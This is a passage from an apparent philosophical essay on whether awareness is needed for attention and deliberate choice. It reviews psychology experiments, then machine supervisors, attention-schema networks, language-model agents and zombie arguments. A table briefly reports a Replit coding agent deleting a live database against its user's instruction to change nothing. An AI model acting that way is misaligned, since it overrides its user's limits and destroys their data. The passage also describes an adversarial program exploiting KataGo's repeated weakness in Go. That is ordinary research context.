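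*The Flexible Nature of Unconscious Cognition* (Wokke, van Gaal and colleagues, 2011) reports a result that is harder to explain in this way. Each trial began with a visible cue showing which shape, a square or a diamond, would mean "don't press" (the no-go shape). A hidden square or diamond followed, and then a visible one to respond to. When the visible shape was no-go, people held back about 70 per cent of the time overall, and 10.8 per cent more often if the hidden shape was also no-go.

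If the rates were roughly 75 and 65 per cent, someone guessing the hidden shape from whether people held back would be right about 55 per cent of the time. When the 24 people in the analysis tried to name the shape themselves, they were right only 49.3 per cent of the time. Their behaviour therefore seems to have reflected the hidden shape better than their reports did.

Because the meaning of each shape kept changing, people could not have learned a fixed habit of stopping at a square. But a hidden shape may have made a matching visible shape easier to recognise. That would help people hold back when both were no-go shapes, and slow them down when a hidden no-go shape came before a visible go shape, which is what happened. Brain recordings partly counter this objection. When Wokke and colleagues averaged over trials with matching and mismatching shapes, they still found slightly stronger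 signs of inhibition after hidden no-go shapes.

### What people had prepared beforehand

As in the attention experiments, people in nearly all of these studies already knew their task and had usually practised with signals they could see. Hepler and Albarracin (2013) raise this objection to earlier work on unconscious inhibition. They think it implies that people need consciousness beforehand, when they take on the task. They compare it to research on fear, in which people who told themselves "When I see blood, I will remain calm" later automatically reacted less to frightening pictures, whereas people who only resolved to stay calm did not.

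In their own experiments, Hepler and Albarracin instead flashed hidden words about action or inaction, which they had never linked to a response. Lin and Murray note that these words changed a sign of inhibition in brain activity but not what people did. Wokke and colleagues also concede that people in their experiment were always aware of the rule, and say the next step is to test whether an unseen stimulus can set the rule itself.

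There is better evidence for a limit when people have to discover a useful rule for themselves. Kunde and colleagues describe a version of the Stroop task in which a colour word came before a patch of colour and usually named the wrong colour. When people saw the words, they learned to prepare the opposite response and became faster when the word was misleading. When they did not see the words, a misleading word slowed them down as usual, even though the same strategy would have worked. The hidden words were also shown for less time, which could have affected the result, but a later experiment that kept the timing constant also found no benefit from hidden words that were usually wrong.

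Kunde and colleagues conclude that an unseen signal can trigger a kind of control if it directly indicates what to do, but usually can't if people have to infer what to do from a pattern over many trials. This does not prove that people need awareness to find the pattern, because unseen signals may be too weak to build up a lasting record.

The objection about instructions is also weaker than it may seem. A conscious person who understands instructions will normally be aware of them, and experimenters have no ordinary way to explain a task to someone without her noticing. People were aware of their task in every experiment because of how psychologists run experiments, which leaves open whether they needed to be aware of it.

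### Starting an act

In 1983 the physiologist Benjamin Libet and his colleagues ran the most famous experiment on choice and awareness. They asked people to flex a hand or finger whenever they felt like it while watching a spot circle a clock face, and then to report where the spot had been when they first felt the urge to move. On average, people reported feeling the urge about 200 milliseconds before they moved. But the readiness potential, a slow electrical build-up over the top of the brain, had begun about 550 milliseconds before the movement.

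Libet concluded that the brain starts a voluntary act before the person is aware of wanting to do it. Hughes (2008) summarises Libet's view as being that consciousness may not be necessary to start an action but may be essential for vetoing it. Van Gaal's results weaken the suggestion about vetoing, since unseen signals can begin to hold a response back. They do not refute it, because Libet was describing people who change their minds for their own reasons, while van Gaal's participants were following a rule about circles.

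The bigger problem is with what the readiness potential measures. In 2012 Aaron Schurger, Jacobo Sitt and Stanislas Dehaene proposed that the build-up is mostly random. In their model, activity *x* drifts up and down, and the person moves when it crosses a threshold. Over each short step of time Δ*t*, it changes by

Δ*x* = (*I* − *kx*)Δ*t* + *cξ*√Δ*t*,

where *I* is a weak, constant push towards moving, *k* is the rate at which activity leaks away, *ξ* is a random number drawn from a bell curve, and *c* sets the size of the random part. Without the random part, *x* would settle at *I*/*k*. If the threshold is a little higher than that, the person will move only when chance fluctuations happen to carry *x* over it.

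Libet's method could make such fluctuations look like a decision. He lined up many recordings by the moment of movement and averaged them. Every recording ends with *x* reaching the threshold, so nearly all of them are rising just before the end, and their average rises smoothly. Similarly, if you averaged a river's water level over the last hour before each flood, the average would climb steadily, even though nothing at the start of the hour had made a flood certain.

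Schurger and colleagues tested this by playing an unpredictable click while people waited to move, and asking them to respond to it as fast as possible. The fastest responses tended to follow a drift in brain activity in the same direction as the readiness potential. We should expect this if the brain is sometimes, by chance, closer to the threshold for moving.

On this account, whatever commits the person to moving happens well after the build-up starts, nearer the time at which she reports the urge, so the start of the build-up is not an unconscious decision. This removes most of the support for Libet's argument that the brain decides first. But the model doesn't imply that awareness pushes *x* over the threshold. The urge might be how the crossing feels, or it might come from her working out afterwards when she must have decided.

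Moving a finger for no reason is also a poor example of deliberate choice. In 2019, Uri Maoz and colleagues compared arbitrary choices with ones that had consequences. People pressed one of two buttons to choose between two charities. On some trials, the choice could decide which charity received $1,000. On others, both would receive $500 whichever button they pressed. A readiness potential appeared before the choices that made no difference but was largely absent before those that mattered.

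So even if Libet had been right about his own experiment, his result might not apply to a driver who has good reasons to prefer the hill. But the missing readiness potential doesn't establish that she decides consciously. The readiness potential is one signal recorded from the scalp, and other processes outside her awareness could still settle the choice before she knew about it.

### Weighing options

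In 2006 Ap Dijksterhuis and colleagues claimed that people make complicated choices better without conscious thought. They gave people either four or twelve facts about each of four imaginary cars. Three quarters of the facts about the best car were favorable, compared with one quarter for the worst. Some people then thought about the cars for four minutes, while others solved anagrams. Thinking helped when there were four facts per car, but with twelve, the people who had solved anagrams picked the best car more often, apparently because they had kept weighing the facts without being aware of it.

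If that were right, the brain would weigh reasons well, perhaps best, outside awareness. Mark Nieuwenstein and colleagues tried to repeat the finding in 2015 with 399 people, far more than in most earlier studies, and found no benefit from distraction. They also combined the results of earlier experiments and saw that the benefit had appeared mainly in small studies, which often overestimate an effect and are more likely to be published if they find one. When they allowed for this, they found no reliable evidence of a benefit.

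Distracted people might still weigh options unconsciously and choose as well as everyone else, but no better. In these experiments, even equally good choices would be weak evidence of unconscious weighing, because people had read every fact about the cars consciously. They may have formed a favourite while reading and remembered it after the anagrams, without any weighing in between.

Weighing reasons requires letting one fact change the importance of another, as when rain matters to the driver only because the river road floods. Experiments with hidden information test this more basic ability. In an experiment by Anthony Marcel that Ansorge and colleagues recount, people read an ambiguous word such as "bank" after another word that suggested one of its meanings. When they saw the earlier word, the ambiguous word made only words related to the fitting meaning easier to recognise. When a mask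 hid the earlier word, words related to either meaning became easier to recognise. The hidden word did not rule out the other meaning, though it may have left too weak a trace to do so.

Ansorge and colleagues think that unseen information can at best quickly trigger one of a few responses a person has already prepared, whereas conscious information is available for many goals at once and can change the person's plans. That fits the experiments they review. But psychologists have hardly tested whether people can compare several options for reasons they are unaware of, and it is hard to see how psychologists could hide from someone all the reasons for a choice as complex as the driver's.

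### Judging a choice afterwards

To choose well, a person also needs some sense of how likely she is to be right, so that she knows when to look for more information. In 2011 Navindra Persaud and colleagues studied this in GY, the man with blindsight who had taken part in the attention experiments. He judged what had appeared in his sighted or blind field, then bet a high or low amount on his answer. The researchers made the task harder in his sighted field, which lowered his accuracy there to 76 per cent, close to the 79 per cent in his blind field.

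He was therefore about equally good at the task in both fields, but he could tell better in the sighted field when he was right. The correlation between his bets and his accuracy was 0.52 in the sighted field and 0.30 in the blind field. If he had bet high exactly as often as he was right, he would have bet high after about 88 per cent of his correct answers and 36 per cent of his mistakes in the sighted field. In the blind field, he would have bet high after about 85 per cent of his correct answers and 55 per cent of his mistakes.

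This comparison is one of the few that nearly hold information constant while awareness varies. But it involves only one man, whose brain had been damaged for decades, and a cautious person may bet low even when he is fairly sure. His judgment in the blind field also had some value, since 0.30 is well above zero.

People also correct themselves after mistakes, and this seems to happen at more than one level. In 2001, Sander Nieuwenhuis and colleagues asked people to look away from a flash as soon as it appeared. People often glanced towards it first without noticing that they had. An early electrical sign of error from the front of the brain was about as strong after unnoticed glances as after noticed ones. A later sign was much stronger when people noticed, and they slowed down on the next trial only when they had noticed. Kunde and colleagues report a similar result from van Gaal's group,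 in which people slowed down after failing to obey a stop signal they could see, but not after failing to obey a hidden one.

But skilled typists can slow down after mistakes they don't know about. In 2010 Gordon Logan and Matthew Crump secretly corrected some of typists' errors on the screen and inserted errors the typists had not made. The typists mostly took the blame for inserted errors and the credit for corrected ones. Their fingers slowed after real errors, including those the computer had corrected, but not after inserted ones. So some part of the typing skill registered what the fingers had done even when the typist was wrong about it.

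It is less clear whether people adjust after an unseen difficulty, as opposed to a mistake. van Gaal, Lamme and Ridderinkhof (2010), in *Unconsciously Triggered Conflict Adaptation*, found that a hidden shape suggesting the wrong response made people less susceptible to such shapes on the next trial. Ansorge and colleagues point out that several other studies failed to find this. Even if people were unaware of the shape, they might have become more careful because they noticed its effects, such as a slow response or a vague feeling that something was wrong.

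### How much of a choice can run without awareness

The evidence that choice can happen without awareness is strongest for the parts that need only a signal and a prepared response. Unseen stimuli can activate one of two tasks that a person already has in mind, influence which one she picks when free to choose, and begin to inhibit a movement. The brain can also register some mistakes that the person doesn't notice. Most of these effects are small, and imperfect tests of awareness have probably exaggerated some, but researchers have found them with enough different methods that it would be surprising if none were real. It is less clear whether starting a movement requires awareness, because Libet's evidence that the start comes before awareness now looks weak, and there is no evidence that awareness causes it.

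Nobody has shown that people can build a new plan or compare several options using information they are unaware of. People also seem to know less about how well they have chosen when they choose using such information. These abilities distinguish deliberate choice from habit, so a defender of consciousness can reasonably say that the experiments have so far not addressed the most important part of deliberate choice. But the experiments have not shown that awareness is necessary for it. Ansorge and colleagues accept that awareness may only make such control much easier. They also suggest that awareness may accompany control because both depend on holding information in working memory, the brain's short-term store for information in use.

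That would explain where the gap appears. To choose between the hill road and the river road, the driver has to keep both in mind along with the rain, and a signal that fades within a second can't help her do that for long. People can usually report what they are holding in mind, so experiments that use brief, hidden signals tend to remove the memory and the awareness together.

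## Whether a machine supervisor can direct attention and choose

Unlike psychologists, engineers can build a control system from known parts and see what it does. To test step (2) of the argument, we need only ask whether a supervisory process in a machine can direct attention and choose deliberately. We can leave open whether any machine has experience.

### Four designs

Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence, described a very simple supervisor in *The Society of Mind* (1986). He imagined a brain in two parts. The A-brain senses and acts on the world, while the B-brain senses and acts on only the A-brain. B doesn't need to understand what A is doing. If A keeps repeating itself, B makes it do something else, and if A gets lost in details, B makes it take a broader view. Minsky compared B to a management consultant, who can judge how a client works without knowing her trade.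 In a self-driving car, a B-brain could detect that the route planner had sent the car to the closed bridge three times and block that route, without any information about what a bridge is.

In 1983 the psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird compared the conscious mind to the operating system of a computer that runs several processes at once. Two processes can deadlock, each waiting for the other to finish, and a processor at the top of the system can break the deadlock if it has the power to override them. In his account, the operating system also has a model of what the whole system can do, but not of how it does it. With this model, a system could take into account that it can look up a street name but needs several seconds, which matters if the next junction is close. The model has to be incomplete, because a complete one would contain a model of itself, which would contain another, and so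 on for ever.

The philosopher Aaron Sloman and his student Luc Beaudoin added a layer they called meta-management, which monitors and redirects a machine's own planning. Beaudoin's example was a robot nursemaid in charge of robot babies that run out of charge and fall into ditches. While the nursemaid plans how to recharge one baby, others get into trouble, and a filter keeps these new problems from interrupting unless they are urgent enough. Meta-management can change how urgent they have to be, or force a decision if the nursemaid has been dithering between two babies. Sloman thought people have only partial control of this kind. In grief, for example, thoughts of the dead person keep getting past the filter however much the mourner wants to think about something else.

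Minsky and Johnson-Laird made the supervisor a separate component, and Sloman made it a layer. Baars's global workspace spreads the job across the system. In *What is consciousness, and could machines have it?*, Dehaene, Lau and Kouider (2017) describe the brain as many specialised processors working in parallel, with a workspace that can hold very little at once. Pieces of information compete to enter the workspace, which holds the winner for a while and makes it available to all the processors. Dehaene and his colleagues point out that thirsty elephants can walk straight to a water hole up to 50 kilometres away. To do this, they must combine what they sense and remember, choose one water hole, stick to that choice and coordinate their other actions with it. In a car with a workspace, a low-fuel signal would reach the route planner, the speed controller and the memory for petrol stations,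 instead of only turning on a light.

Supervising takes more than broadcasting information, which even a loudspeaker can do. Dehaene and colleagues treat self-monitoring as a second ability, which includes estimating how likely a decision is to be right and detecting mistakes. They hold that the brain can broadcast information without monitoring itself, and can monitor itself without broadcasting. A system with both abilities could do a supervisor's work without a supervisor in any one place. For example, a goal in the workspace could influence which information enters next, and low confidence could keep a question there longer. The argument requires only a supervisory process, so a distributed one would count.

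### A controller with a model of its own attention

In *A Mechanistic Theory of Consciousness*, Graziano and Webb (2014) explain why a brain might need an attention schema, a simplified model of its own attention. They compare it to the plastic soldiers that a general might keep on a map when controlling an army. The soldiers look little like the army, but they help him track it and predict what it will do. The brain's model of the body omits the bones and the proteins in the muscles, and an attention schema would similarly omit the nerve cells. It would represent what the brain is attending to and what is likely to follow from that.

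If attention schema theory is right, a machine should control its attention better with a model of that attention than without one. Wilterson and Graziano tested this with a game of catch in *The attention schema theory in a neural network agent* (2021). A ball falls down a grid of 100 squares in ten steps, changing direction at an unpredictable point, and a small neural network moves a paddle to catch it. The network can also move a window of nine squares, its "spotlight" of attention, and random noise covers the grid outside that window. The window starts on the ball, and the network gains half a point for each step the ball is inside it and loses half a point for each step the ball is outside. The attention schema is a second grid that shows where the window is and nothing about the ball.

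After 150,000 training games, networks with the schema scored about 3.5 out of 5 for tracking, meaning the window contained the ball on about 8.5 of the ten steps. Networks trained without the schema scored about 0.4, or 5.4 steps. They could have done better, because a clear patch in a noisy picture already shows roughly where the window is. Wilterson and Graziano allow that a larger network, or one with more training, might have learned to do without the schema. They also switched off the schema in networks that had trained with it, and the scores fell sharply. This is weaker evidence, because most systems do worse when they lose an input they have learned to use.

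Wilterson and Graziano had built the schema into their network. In *Computational characterization of the role of an attention schema*, Piefke, Doerig and colleagues (2024) asked whether a network would develop one by itself. In a slightly different version of the game, they gave a network a second grid with a black square that it could move independently of the window, and did not reward it for making the square follow the window. The network scored 3.74 out of 4 for tracking, about the same as a network with a built-in schema (3.73). A network trained without the square scored −0.39. The scores with and without the square correspond to about 7.7 and 3.6 correct steps out of eight.

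The square gave useful hints about the window's position without copying it. When Piefke and colleagues trained another network to locate the window, it was right 60 per cent of the time from the noisy picture alone and 81 per cent from the picture and the square together. The square helped most when the noise was moderate. When the noise turned everything outside the window black, the window was obvious anyway. But Piefke and colleagues had removed the original network's memory for earlier steps, so the square may have served partly as a notepad. They acknowledge that a memory or a larger network might make a schema less useful.

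Farrell, Ziman and Graziano (2024), in *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks*, used transformers, the type of network behind most chatbots, to study how a schema affects cooperation. The networks learned to tell two kinds of picture apart, such as golf balls and garbage trucks, and some also learned to predict their own attention. A second network then had to judge whether a record of the first one's attention was genuine or scrambled. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. The second network was right 81 per cent of the time when both networks had a schema, 71 when only the first did, 55 when only the second did and 53 when neither did.

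So a schema mainly made a network's attention easier for another network to recognise. But the networks with a schema also had extra layers that set many of their attention scores to zero, which may have made the genuine records more distinctive even if the networks had no useful model of themselves. In another experiment, pairs of networks coloured in a picture together and lost reward when both chose the same spot. Pairs with schemas earned an average reward of 2.04, compared with 1.76 for pairs without them.

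The networks with schemas were no better at the original task, telling pictures apart. That counts a little against the idea that a schema improves control of one's own attention, though this task may not take much control. In their 2026 position paper, *Frontiers of Self-Attention and Artificial Consciousness*, Normandale, Afsharnia and colleagues say that attention schemas have consistently improved cooperation in artificial networks. They cite all three of these studies, but in the first two a single network played catch by itself, which involves no cooperation.

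Even the simplest of these networks moves its window to serve a goal, which is top-down attention as defined here, though a very limited kind. The reward gives the network one fixed goal, and everything else in the picture is irrelevant to that goal, so the network never has to switch goals as the driver does when she stops going over her quarrel and looks for a street name.

### Language models that manage other language models

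Language models contain "attention layers", so it can seem obvious that they direct their attention. An attention layer calculates how much each piece of a text should affect the processing of another piece. It gives each piece a score, and if the score of piece *j* is *s*ⱼ, its weight is

exp(*s*ⱼ) / Σ exp(*s*ᵢ),

where the sum runs over all the pieces. With two pieces that score 2 and 1, the weights are about 73 and 27 per cent. This selects some information at the expense of the rest, but an attention layer is not by itself top-down control. The weights follow from the text and from what the network learned in training, and no part of the layer compares them with a goal or corrects them. The layer is closer to contention scheduling than to a supervisor. An instruction such as "name the colour of the ink" can still change the scores, because it is part of the text. To find out how well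 a goal controls what the whole system does, we have to look at its behaviour.

Some systems now use one language model to manage others. In June 2025 the AI company Anthropic described a research tool in which a lead model divides a question into parts, writes a plan and gives each part to another model, which searches for information and reports back. The lead model then either writes an answer or starts more searches. It saves its plan outside its own limited text window so that it keeps the plan during a long job. The lead model is a supervisor in the argument's sense, and the processes it monitors and steers are much more capable than a schema for braking.

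In Anthropic's own tests, its Claude Opus 4 model did 90 per cent better when it led a team of smaller models than when it worked alone. Some of this improvement probably came from processing more text. The company found that the amount of text a system processed explained 80 per cent of the variation in scores on a web-browsing test, and that these teams processed about fifteen times as much text as an ordinary chat. Early versions also managed badly, sometimes sending out 50 helpers for a simple question, until engineers wrote instructions about how much effort each kind of question deserved.

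Researchers have also given language models the tests that neuropsychologists use on patients with frontal lobe damage. Guangfu Hao and colleagues reported in 2025 that three leading models matched or outperformed people on the Wisconsin card-sorting test, but only when they received the cards as written descriptions and could reason step by step in writing. Written reasoning may serve some of the functions of working memory, because it keeps the latest feedback and the current rule in text that the model can use. The models' training data may also have included descriptions of this well-known test.

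The Stroop test gave a less favourable result. Suketu Patel and colleagues found in 2025 that language models became worse at naming the ink colours of mismatched colour words as the list grew longer. In *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (2025), Karin de Langis and colleagues compared models with people on several tests of control. Most of the models had a larger working memory than people, but they did not perform better on tasks that required holding back an automatic response or adapting to a change. All these researchers used models from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

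Normandale and colleagues cite a 2026 study as evidence that the largest language models monitor and adjust their attention when noise disturbs their internal activity. But a language model could return to the subject after such a disturbance without having a model of its own attention, because its earlier words are part of the text it is processing and it could detect from them that it had left the subject.

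Norman and Shallice's five situations provide a way of summarising how well these systems do a supervisor's work.

| Situation | How language-model agents do |
|---|---|
| Planning or deciding | Well: a lead model can divide up a question and assign the parts |
| Troubleshooting | Fairly well: Anthropic's agents often found a way round a faulty tool once they had the information that it was failing |
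| New or poorly learned tasks | Often well, if someone can describe the task in words |
| Danger or technical difficulty | Unreliably: in July 2025 a coding agent made by the company Replit deleted a live database although its user had told it to change nothing |
| Overcoming a strong habit | Mixed: good at card sorting under favourable conditions, poor at long Stroop lists |

The entries for danger and troubleshooting each rest on a single report, so they show what can happen but not how often. The overall pattern still shows that these agents plan better than they restrain themselves, yet planning is the part of the job that Norman and Shallice left almost unexplained.

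### Whether a program can correct its own mistakes

A program can easily compare two roads. Suppose the hill road takes 30 minutes. The river road takes 20, but if it has flooded, the driver must turn back and loses another 40. After a day of rain, the chance of a flood might be 50 per cent, so the river road takes 20 + 0.5 × 40 = 40 minutes on average and the program selects the hill road. In dry weather, with a 5 per cent chance of a flood, the average is 22 minutes and it selects the river road. So one fact, the weather, changes the importance of another, the possible delay, as weighing reasons requires. The programmer supplied the options and travel times in this example, but a language model can suggest options of its own.

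Pierson and Trout deny that this is choosing, partly because they believe a real choice is free. They also argue that programs lack an ability that free choice provides. Every program, they say, will eventually meet a situation its programmers did not foresee, or will turn out to contain a mistake. A second program can correct the first, but the second may also be wrong and need a third. The chain has to end somewhere, and nothing corrects the last program. They conclude that a program will get stuck in some of its mistakes, whereas a conscious creature can step outside its programming by an effort of attention.

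They give the example of the *Sphex* wasp, which leaves a paralysed cricket at the entrance to her burrow while she checks inside. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches, she drags it back and checks the burrow again, however many times he moves it. But a Minsky-style B-brain could end the loop with one fixed rule, such as "after three repetitions, skip a step". The French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre, who first described the experiment, found that wasps from another colony did something similar, dragging the cricket straight in after two or three interruptions.

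Pierson and Trout would reply that the fixed rule will fail somewhere too. It will, but this shows only that no program can correct every possible mistake, and a good chooser doesn't have to. If a route planner is wrong on 10 per cent of trips and a checking program catches nine in ten of those mistakes, 1 per cent of trips go wrong. A second checker that catches nine in ten of the mistakes the first one misses would reduce this to 0.1 per cent, even though nothing checks the second one.

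Correctors also don't have to form a chain. Dehaene and colleagues describe a theory that people detect their own slips quickly because two brain circuits process the same information separately, and a disagreement between them signals an error. Neither circuit is in charge of the other. In Anthropic's research system, one agent repeatedly tried a faulty tool and then rewrote the tool's instructions, and later agents finished their tasks in 40 per cent less time. That agent could make mistakes too, but it could check its changes by trying the tool.

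The same regress can arise for conscious people. Pierson and Trout point out that a person can't always decide when to think by thinking about it, because she would then have to think about when to do that. They propose that unconscious processes give her an "inkling", like the slight feeling in the riddle about the widow's sister. But when those processes miss a problem, she gets no inkling and carries on with her mistake. When she does get one, she either thinks about whether to follow it up, which restarts the regress, or follows it up without checking whether she should. So she too ends up relying on a process that nothing corrects.

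Pierson and Trout argue that people can't be running a perfect self-correcting program, because they never correct many of their mistakes. By the same reasoning, people don't have a perfect power of free self-correction either. A machine shouldn't have to correct itself perfectly if a conscious person doesn't.

### What has happened to learning programs since 2005

Pierson and Trout said in 2005 that learning programs can adapt only to new conditions for which someone has programmed them. They said that people need to watch financial trading programs in case the market changes, and that chess programs have similar problems.

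In 2017 the AI company DeepMind gave its program AlphaZero the rules of chess and no examples of human play. AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, then won 28 games and drew 72 in a 100-game match against Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs at the time. Nobody had programmed its strategies. Language models can even carry out tasks that their developers never thought of. If "programmed for" means that a programmer anticipated the situation, Pierson and Trout's claim is now false.

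Pierson and Trout might mean only that a fixed learning method limits what a program can learn. That is true of AlphaZero, but a brain's ways of learning also limit what it can learn, unless free will can overcome those limits, which is what they were trying to establish.

A very capable program can keep making the same mistake. In 2023 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues reported that they had trained a program to find weaknesses in KataGo, which plays the board game Go better than any human. Their program won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo, mostly by letting it surround a group of stones and then surrounding KataGo's stones in turn. Human players learned to use the same trick. KataGo kept losing in the same way because it was not learning during these games, whereas a person would probably have become suspicious after a few defeats. Its developers later trained it on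 games of this kind, which reduced the weakness but did not entirely remove it.

This is a real difference between people and many present systems, which learn little or nothing after training. It is a reason to build a machine that keeps learning and monitors its own results, but no reason to think the machine would also need a will free of causes.

### Choices that the reasons leave open

The Australian judge and philosopher David Hodgson offered a different argument that machines can't choose as we do. He held that consciousness is for "plausible reasoning", in which a person decides although her reasons are inconclusive and can't be weighed on a common scale. Philosophy Now's *Rationality Plus Consciousness Equals Free Will by David Hodgson* gives his example of judging whether a painting is good. People can do this reasonably, if fallibly, even though no formula takes them from the colours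 and shapes to a verdict. In Hodgson's view, the laws of nature leave such decisions open, and the conscious person settles them.

The calculation about the two roads avoided this difficulty because it measured everything in minutes. The real driver may also care that the hill is beautiful at dusk, that she promised to be home by seven and that floods frighten her. Hodgson would say that no rule fixes how many minutes a view is worth. A programmer could assign it a number, but the program would then only be applying the programmer's judgment.

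Hodgson argues that because no formal rule settles what she *should* do, no lawful process settles what she *will* do, but this doesn't follow. Even if she can't state a rule for trading a view against a promise, her brain may still combine the two in a way that depends entirely on its present state. A review of *Rationality + Consciousness = Free Will* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews makes a similar objection, that unconscious processes could determine a decision even when the person is aware of no decisive reason for it. The reviewer adds that we don't usually choose our beliefs after considering the evidence but find ourselves with them, a view that Hodgson does not discuss.

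Neural networks make the gap in Hodgson's argument easier to see. A network trained on thousands of people's ratings can rate a new photograph roughly as people would, although nobody has written a rule for what makes a photograph good and the network contains nothing recognizable as one. Yet every step it takes is a calculation. The network might only be imitating the judgments in its training data, and Hodgson could insist that imitating a judgment is different from making one. But people also learn their taste partly from others, so he would need to say what, besides consciousness or freedom, making a judgment involves that the network's process lacks.

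Hodgson looked to quantum mechanics for the freedom, since on the usual interpretation it gives only the probabilities of events. According to *Hodgson's Black Box*, he accepted that this might supply "mere randomness" and expected conscious choices to come close to the probabilities that quantum mechanics predicts. Suppose those probabilities, given the state of the driver's brain, are 70 per cent for the hill and 30 per cent for the river. If she could choose a thousand times from exactly that state and took the hill about 700 times, nobody could distinguish her choices from a machine's random draws with the same odds. If she took it 950 times because it was the better road, quantum mechanics would be wrong about her brain, and there is no evidence that it is wrong about any brain.

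Pierson and Trout don't rely on quantum mechanics. They note that physicists have not proved it indeterministic, and that large objects behave as if determined anyway. But they don't explain how an effort that is neither determined nor random could respond to reasons.

Engineers can add randomness to a machine whenever it is useful. Some commercial devices already produce random numbers from quantum events, and a program can use these numbers to break a tie or get out of a loop. Random moves during training helped the catch-playing network learn what worked. But randomness is useful in these cases because another part of the system then keeps the good results and drops the bad ones. If the driver's choice between the hill and the river depended on an undetermined event after she had weighed the rain, the promise and the view, her choice would be less predictable but no more responsive to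 her reasons.

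## Whether a machine supervisor would lack experience

The networks that played catch and the language models that sorted cards did part of a supervisor's work, but nobody measured whether they felt anything. Step (3) of the argument is that a machine could do the whole job without experience. The strength of this claim depends on what "could" means.

An unconscious supervisor may be conceivable, which in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Zombies* means that nobody can rule it out by reasoning alone. It may also be possible under the laws of nature, so that someone with enough skill could build one. And a particular machine, such as a car's route planner, may actually be one. Each of these claims implies the ones before it, but the reverse doesn't hold. A perpetual-motion machine, for example, is conceivable because the idea contains no contradiction, but it would violate the laws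 of physics.

Step (3) requires that an unconscious supervisor be possible under the laws of nature. If those laws gave experience to everything that directs its attention and chooses, no machine could do the job without experience, even if we could easily imagine one that did. The possibility of such a supervisor under different laws would refute only the very strong claim of necessity that Stoljar finds in Armstrong. Step (3) doesn't require an unconscious supervisor to be likely, though. Flanagan and Polger (1995), in *Zombies and the Function of Consciousness*, give the example of the Pope and Mother Teresa having a picnic on the moon, which the laws of nature allowed although nobody expected it.

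Zombies are of limited use here. In the strict sense, a zombie is an exact physical copy of a person that has no experience. Philosophers use zombies mainly to argue against physicalism, the view that everything about us, including experience, is physical. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, even philosophers who think zombies are possible can agree that the laws of nature rule them out. They may think, for instance, that a law links certain brain states to pain, and that a zombie could exist only where that law didn't hold.

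An unconscious supervisor only has to do two jobs. It can be made of anything and work in any way that gets them done, so it doesn't have to be a copy of anyone. Similarly, an aeroplane can fly without flapping its wings, although an exact copy of a flying bird would have to flap. Someone who thinks zombies are impossible, or even inconceivable, can therefore still accept step (3).

### Cold information

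In 1982 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad divided mental processes into "hot" ones, which involve feeling, and "cold" ones, which don't. To tell red from green, a machine only has to respond to them differently, and information about wavelengths is enough for that. To tell whether it has seen a red object before, it also needs a memory. Harnad thought we could easily imagine a machine that sorts objects, learns and forms useful preferences using only cold information.

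He treated the sense of having chosen in the same way. He imagined a device in which one process prepares an action and then waits briefly. If nothing cancels the action, the device carries it out and afterwards labels it as its own choice. A car built like this could prepare to take the hill road, wait half a second in case news came that the hill was blocked too, and then turn and record the turn as chosen. If it skidded on the bend, it would record the skid as something that had happened to it. The car needs only a label to separate these two kinds of movement, and Harnad admitted that such a label would not amount to a feeling of having chosen.

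Flanagan and Polger claim more generally that any intelligent activity, even one we do consciously, can in principle be done without consciousness. They call this conscious inessentialism, and they apply it to a theory very close to the idea of a supervisor. On this theory, the brain does many things at once, and consciousness is a narrow stream that gives a "control center" only the information it needs. Flanagan and Polger reply that, even if this is right, it explains only why the control center gets so little information, not why that information has to be conscious. The driver's control system needs to register that the bridge is closed, that it has rained and that the river road floods, but nothing in the theory requires any of this to feel like something.

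The philosopher Piotr Boltuc goes further, saying that a mechanism in an AI system could in principle fill every function that people attribute to experience. This claim extends step (3) to all functions, so it isn't independent evidence for that step. Boltuc still thinks that engineers could one day build a conscious machine, once they understand how brains produce experience, but that a program alone is unlikely to be enough.

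All three arguments infer that a machine has no experience from a description that doesn't mention experience, and this inference is doubtful. A description of the driver's brain in terms of cells and signals doesn't mention experience either, yet she has it. McDermott, in *A Computational Theory of Consciousness*, makes the point with leeches, whose simple nervous systems scientists can map. When we look at such a map, we feel we can see that no experience is there, just as we do with a computer. But what scientists understand of human brains doesn't look very different in kind. So failing to see experience in a diagram of a machine is little evidence that the machine lacks it.

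Flanagan and Polger also say that, as far as anyone knows, the laws of nature allow intelligent creatures without experience. That is true, but nobody has discovered any laws connecting physical processes with experience. So if a law did rule out unconscious supervisors, we would not know about it.

Harnad himself conjectured that a device with all of a person's abilities might need the kind of self-monitoring that he thought gives us our sense of experience, and that a wholly cold one might be as impossible as trisecting an angle with ruler and compass. Part of his reason was that people are the only things so far that can do everything people do, and people are conscious. But people are only one kind of example, and they have much in common besides their abilities. A supervisor also has far less to do than the device in his conjecture.

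### Monitoring that leaves nothing out

The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought that people find unconscious versions of us easy to imagine only because they imagine something too simple. *The Unimagined Preposterousness of Zombies* (Dennett 1995) describes a "zimbo", a zombie that monitors its own states and has something like beliefs about them. A zimbo can tell you what answering your last question was like. It worries about future pain and wonders why pain has to hurt. Anyone who says that zombies behave exactly as we do has to admit that they are zimboes, because a zombie without this self-monitoring would soon behave differently from us.

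Dennett then asks what a zimbo lacks. Flanagan and Polger had asked why evolution didn't simply connect damage sensors to the right movements and leave out the hurting. Dennett answers that people do have such connections, but other processes can override them. In a creature like us, an injury sets off a struggle between conflicting processes, leaves memories, changes later desires and gives the creature something to complain about. This is close to Norman and Shallice's competition among schemas, in a system that can also reflect on the competition. Dennett thinks that describing all these effects describes the hurting, and that we think something is left over only because of a "fallacy of subtraction".

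Dennett thinks conscious inessentialism mistakes consciousness for a separate part, as someone might mistake health for one. Suppose someone said that anything a healthy person can do, such as swimming the English Channel, could in principle be done by something that wasn't healthy at all, and then asked what health was for. She would be treating health as something we could remove from a body while leaving every organ in perfect working order.

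The comparison shows what sort of thing experience might be, but not that it is one. If we know that all of a woman's organs work perfectly, we can't make sense of the suggestion that she has no health, but most people can still make sense of a zimbo that feels nothing. Dennett says that they are imagining it badly, and challenges them to describe a difference between conscious beings and zombies that isn't just the difference between zimboes and simpler zombies. They may be unable to, but he concedes that he can't prove that the idea of a zombie would disappear if people imagined it properly. His conclusion follows if functionalism is true, but according to the encyclopedia, simply assuming functionalism in an argument against zombies would beg the question.

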